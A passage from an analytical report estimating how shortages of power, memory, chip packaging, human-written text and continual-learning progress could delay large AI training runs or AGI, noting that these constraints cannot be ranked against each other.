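If the ceiling only doubled each year, the delay would be 3.3 years. The table marks the result as a judgement because the growth rate is an assumption. The central estimate also depends on long training runs. A 72-day run would need about twice the available power, which would cause a delay of about half a year at fourfold annual growth. Epoch AI ranks chips as the next constraint, but there is only about a 70% chance that power becomes the limit before chips do.

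Forecasts of when the **memory** shortage will end range from 2028 to 2030, but they don't measure how long it will delay projects. A shortage lasting until 2030 could delay a particular project by only a few months if supply grew quickly in the meantime. The shortage could also end abruptly if memory makers build too much capacity, a risk Howell (2026) raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

More memory might not raise chip output by much at first. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites TrendForce's projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall will narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. If that means 10% of demand, TSMC could package only about 90% of the chips designers want, however much memory they had. TSMC's most advanced logic was also in short supply in the autumn, so it is unclear whether packaging or logic would limit output first.

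An estimate of the delay from a shortage of **human-written text** is badly misleading if it leaves out substitutes. Developers can train models on other data, so none would wait for people to write the missing 500 trillion tokens. That would take more than 20 years, because the stock of text grows by only 4–5% a year. The real delay depends on how many good tokens developers can generate and how much compute each one takes, and nobody has published figures for a run of this size. Expert-written training tasks need their own entry, but there is no public estimate of how many exist or how many are needed.

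The delay for **continual learning** is blank because Khoja's forecast of the end of 2028 is for the whole AGI score. He has since written that newer models make him more confident in that forecast. The delay would be the difference between that date and when he would expect the same score if someone solved memory storage tomorrow, which he hasn't said. Visual reasoning is listed as the next constraint because it was the other large gap that Khoja and Hiscott found in 2025, though it may have shrunk since then.

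These entries don't form a ranking, because only power and text share a target. An analyst could restate all four for the training run, but continual learning would then cause no delay, since the run doesn't need it. Restating them all for AGI would require knowing how much compute AGI takes.
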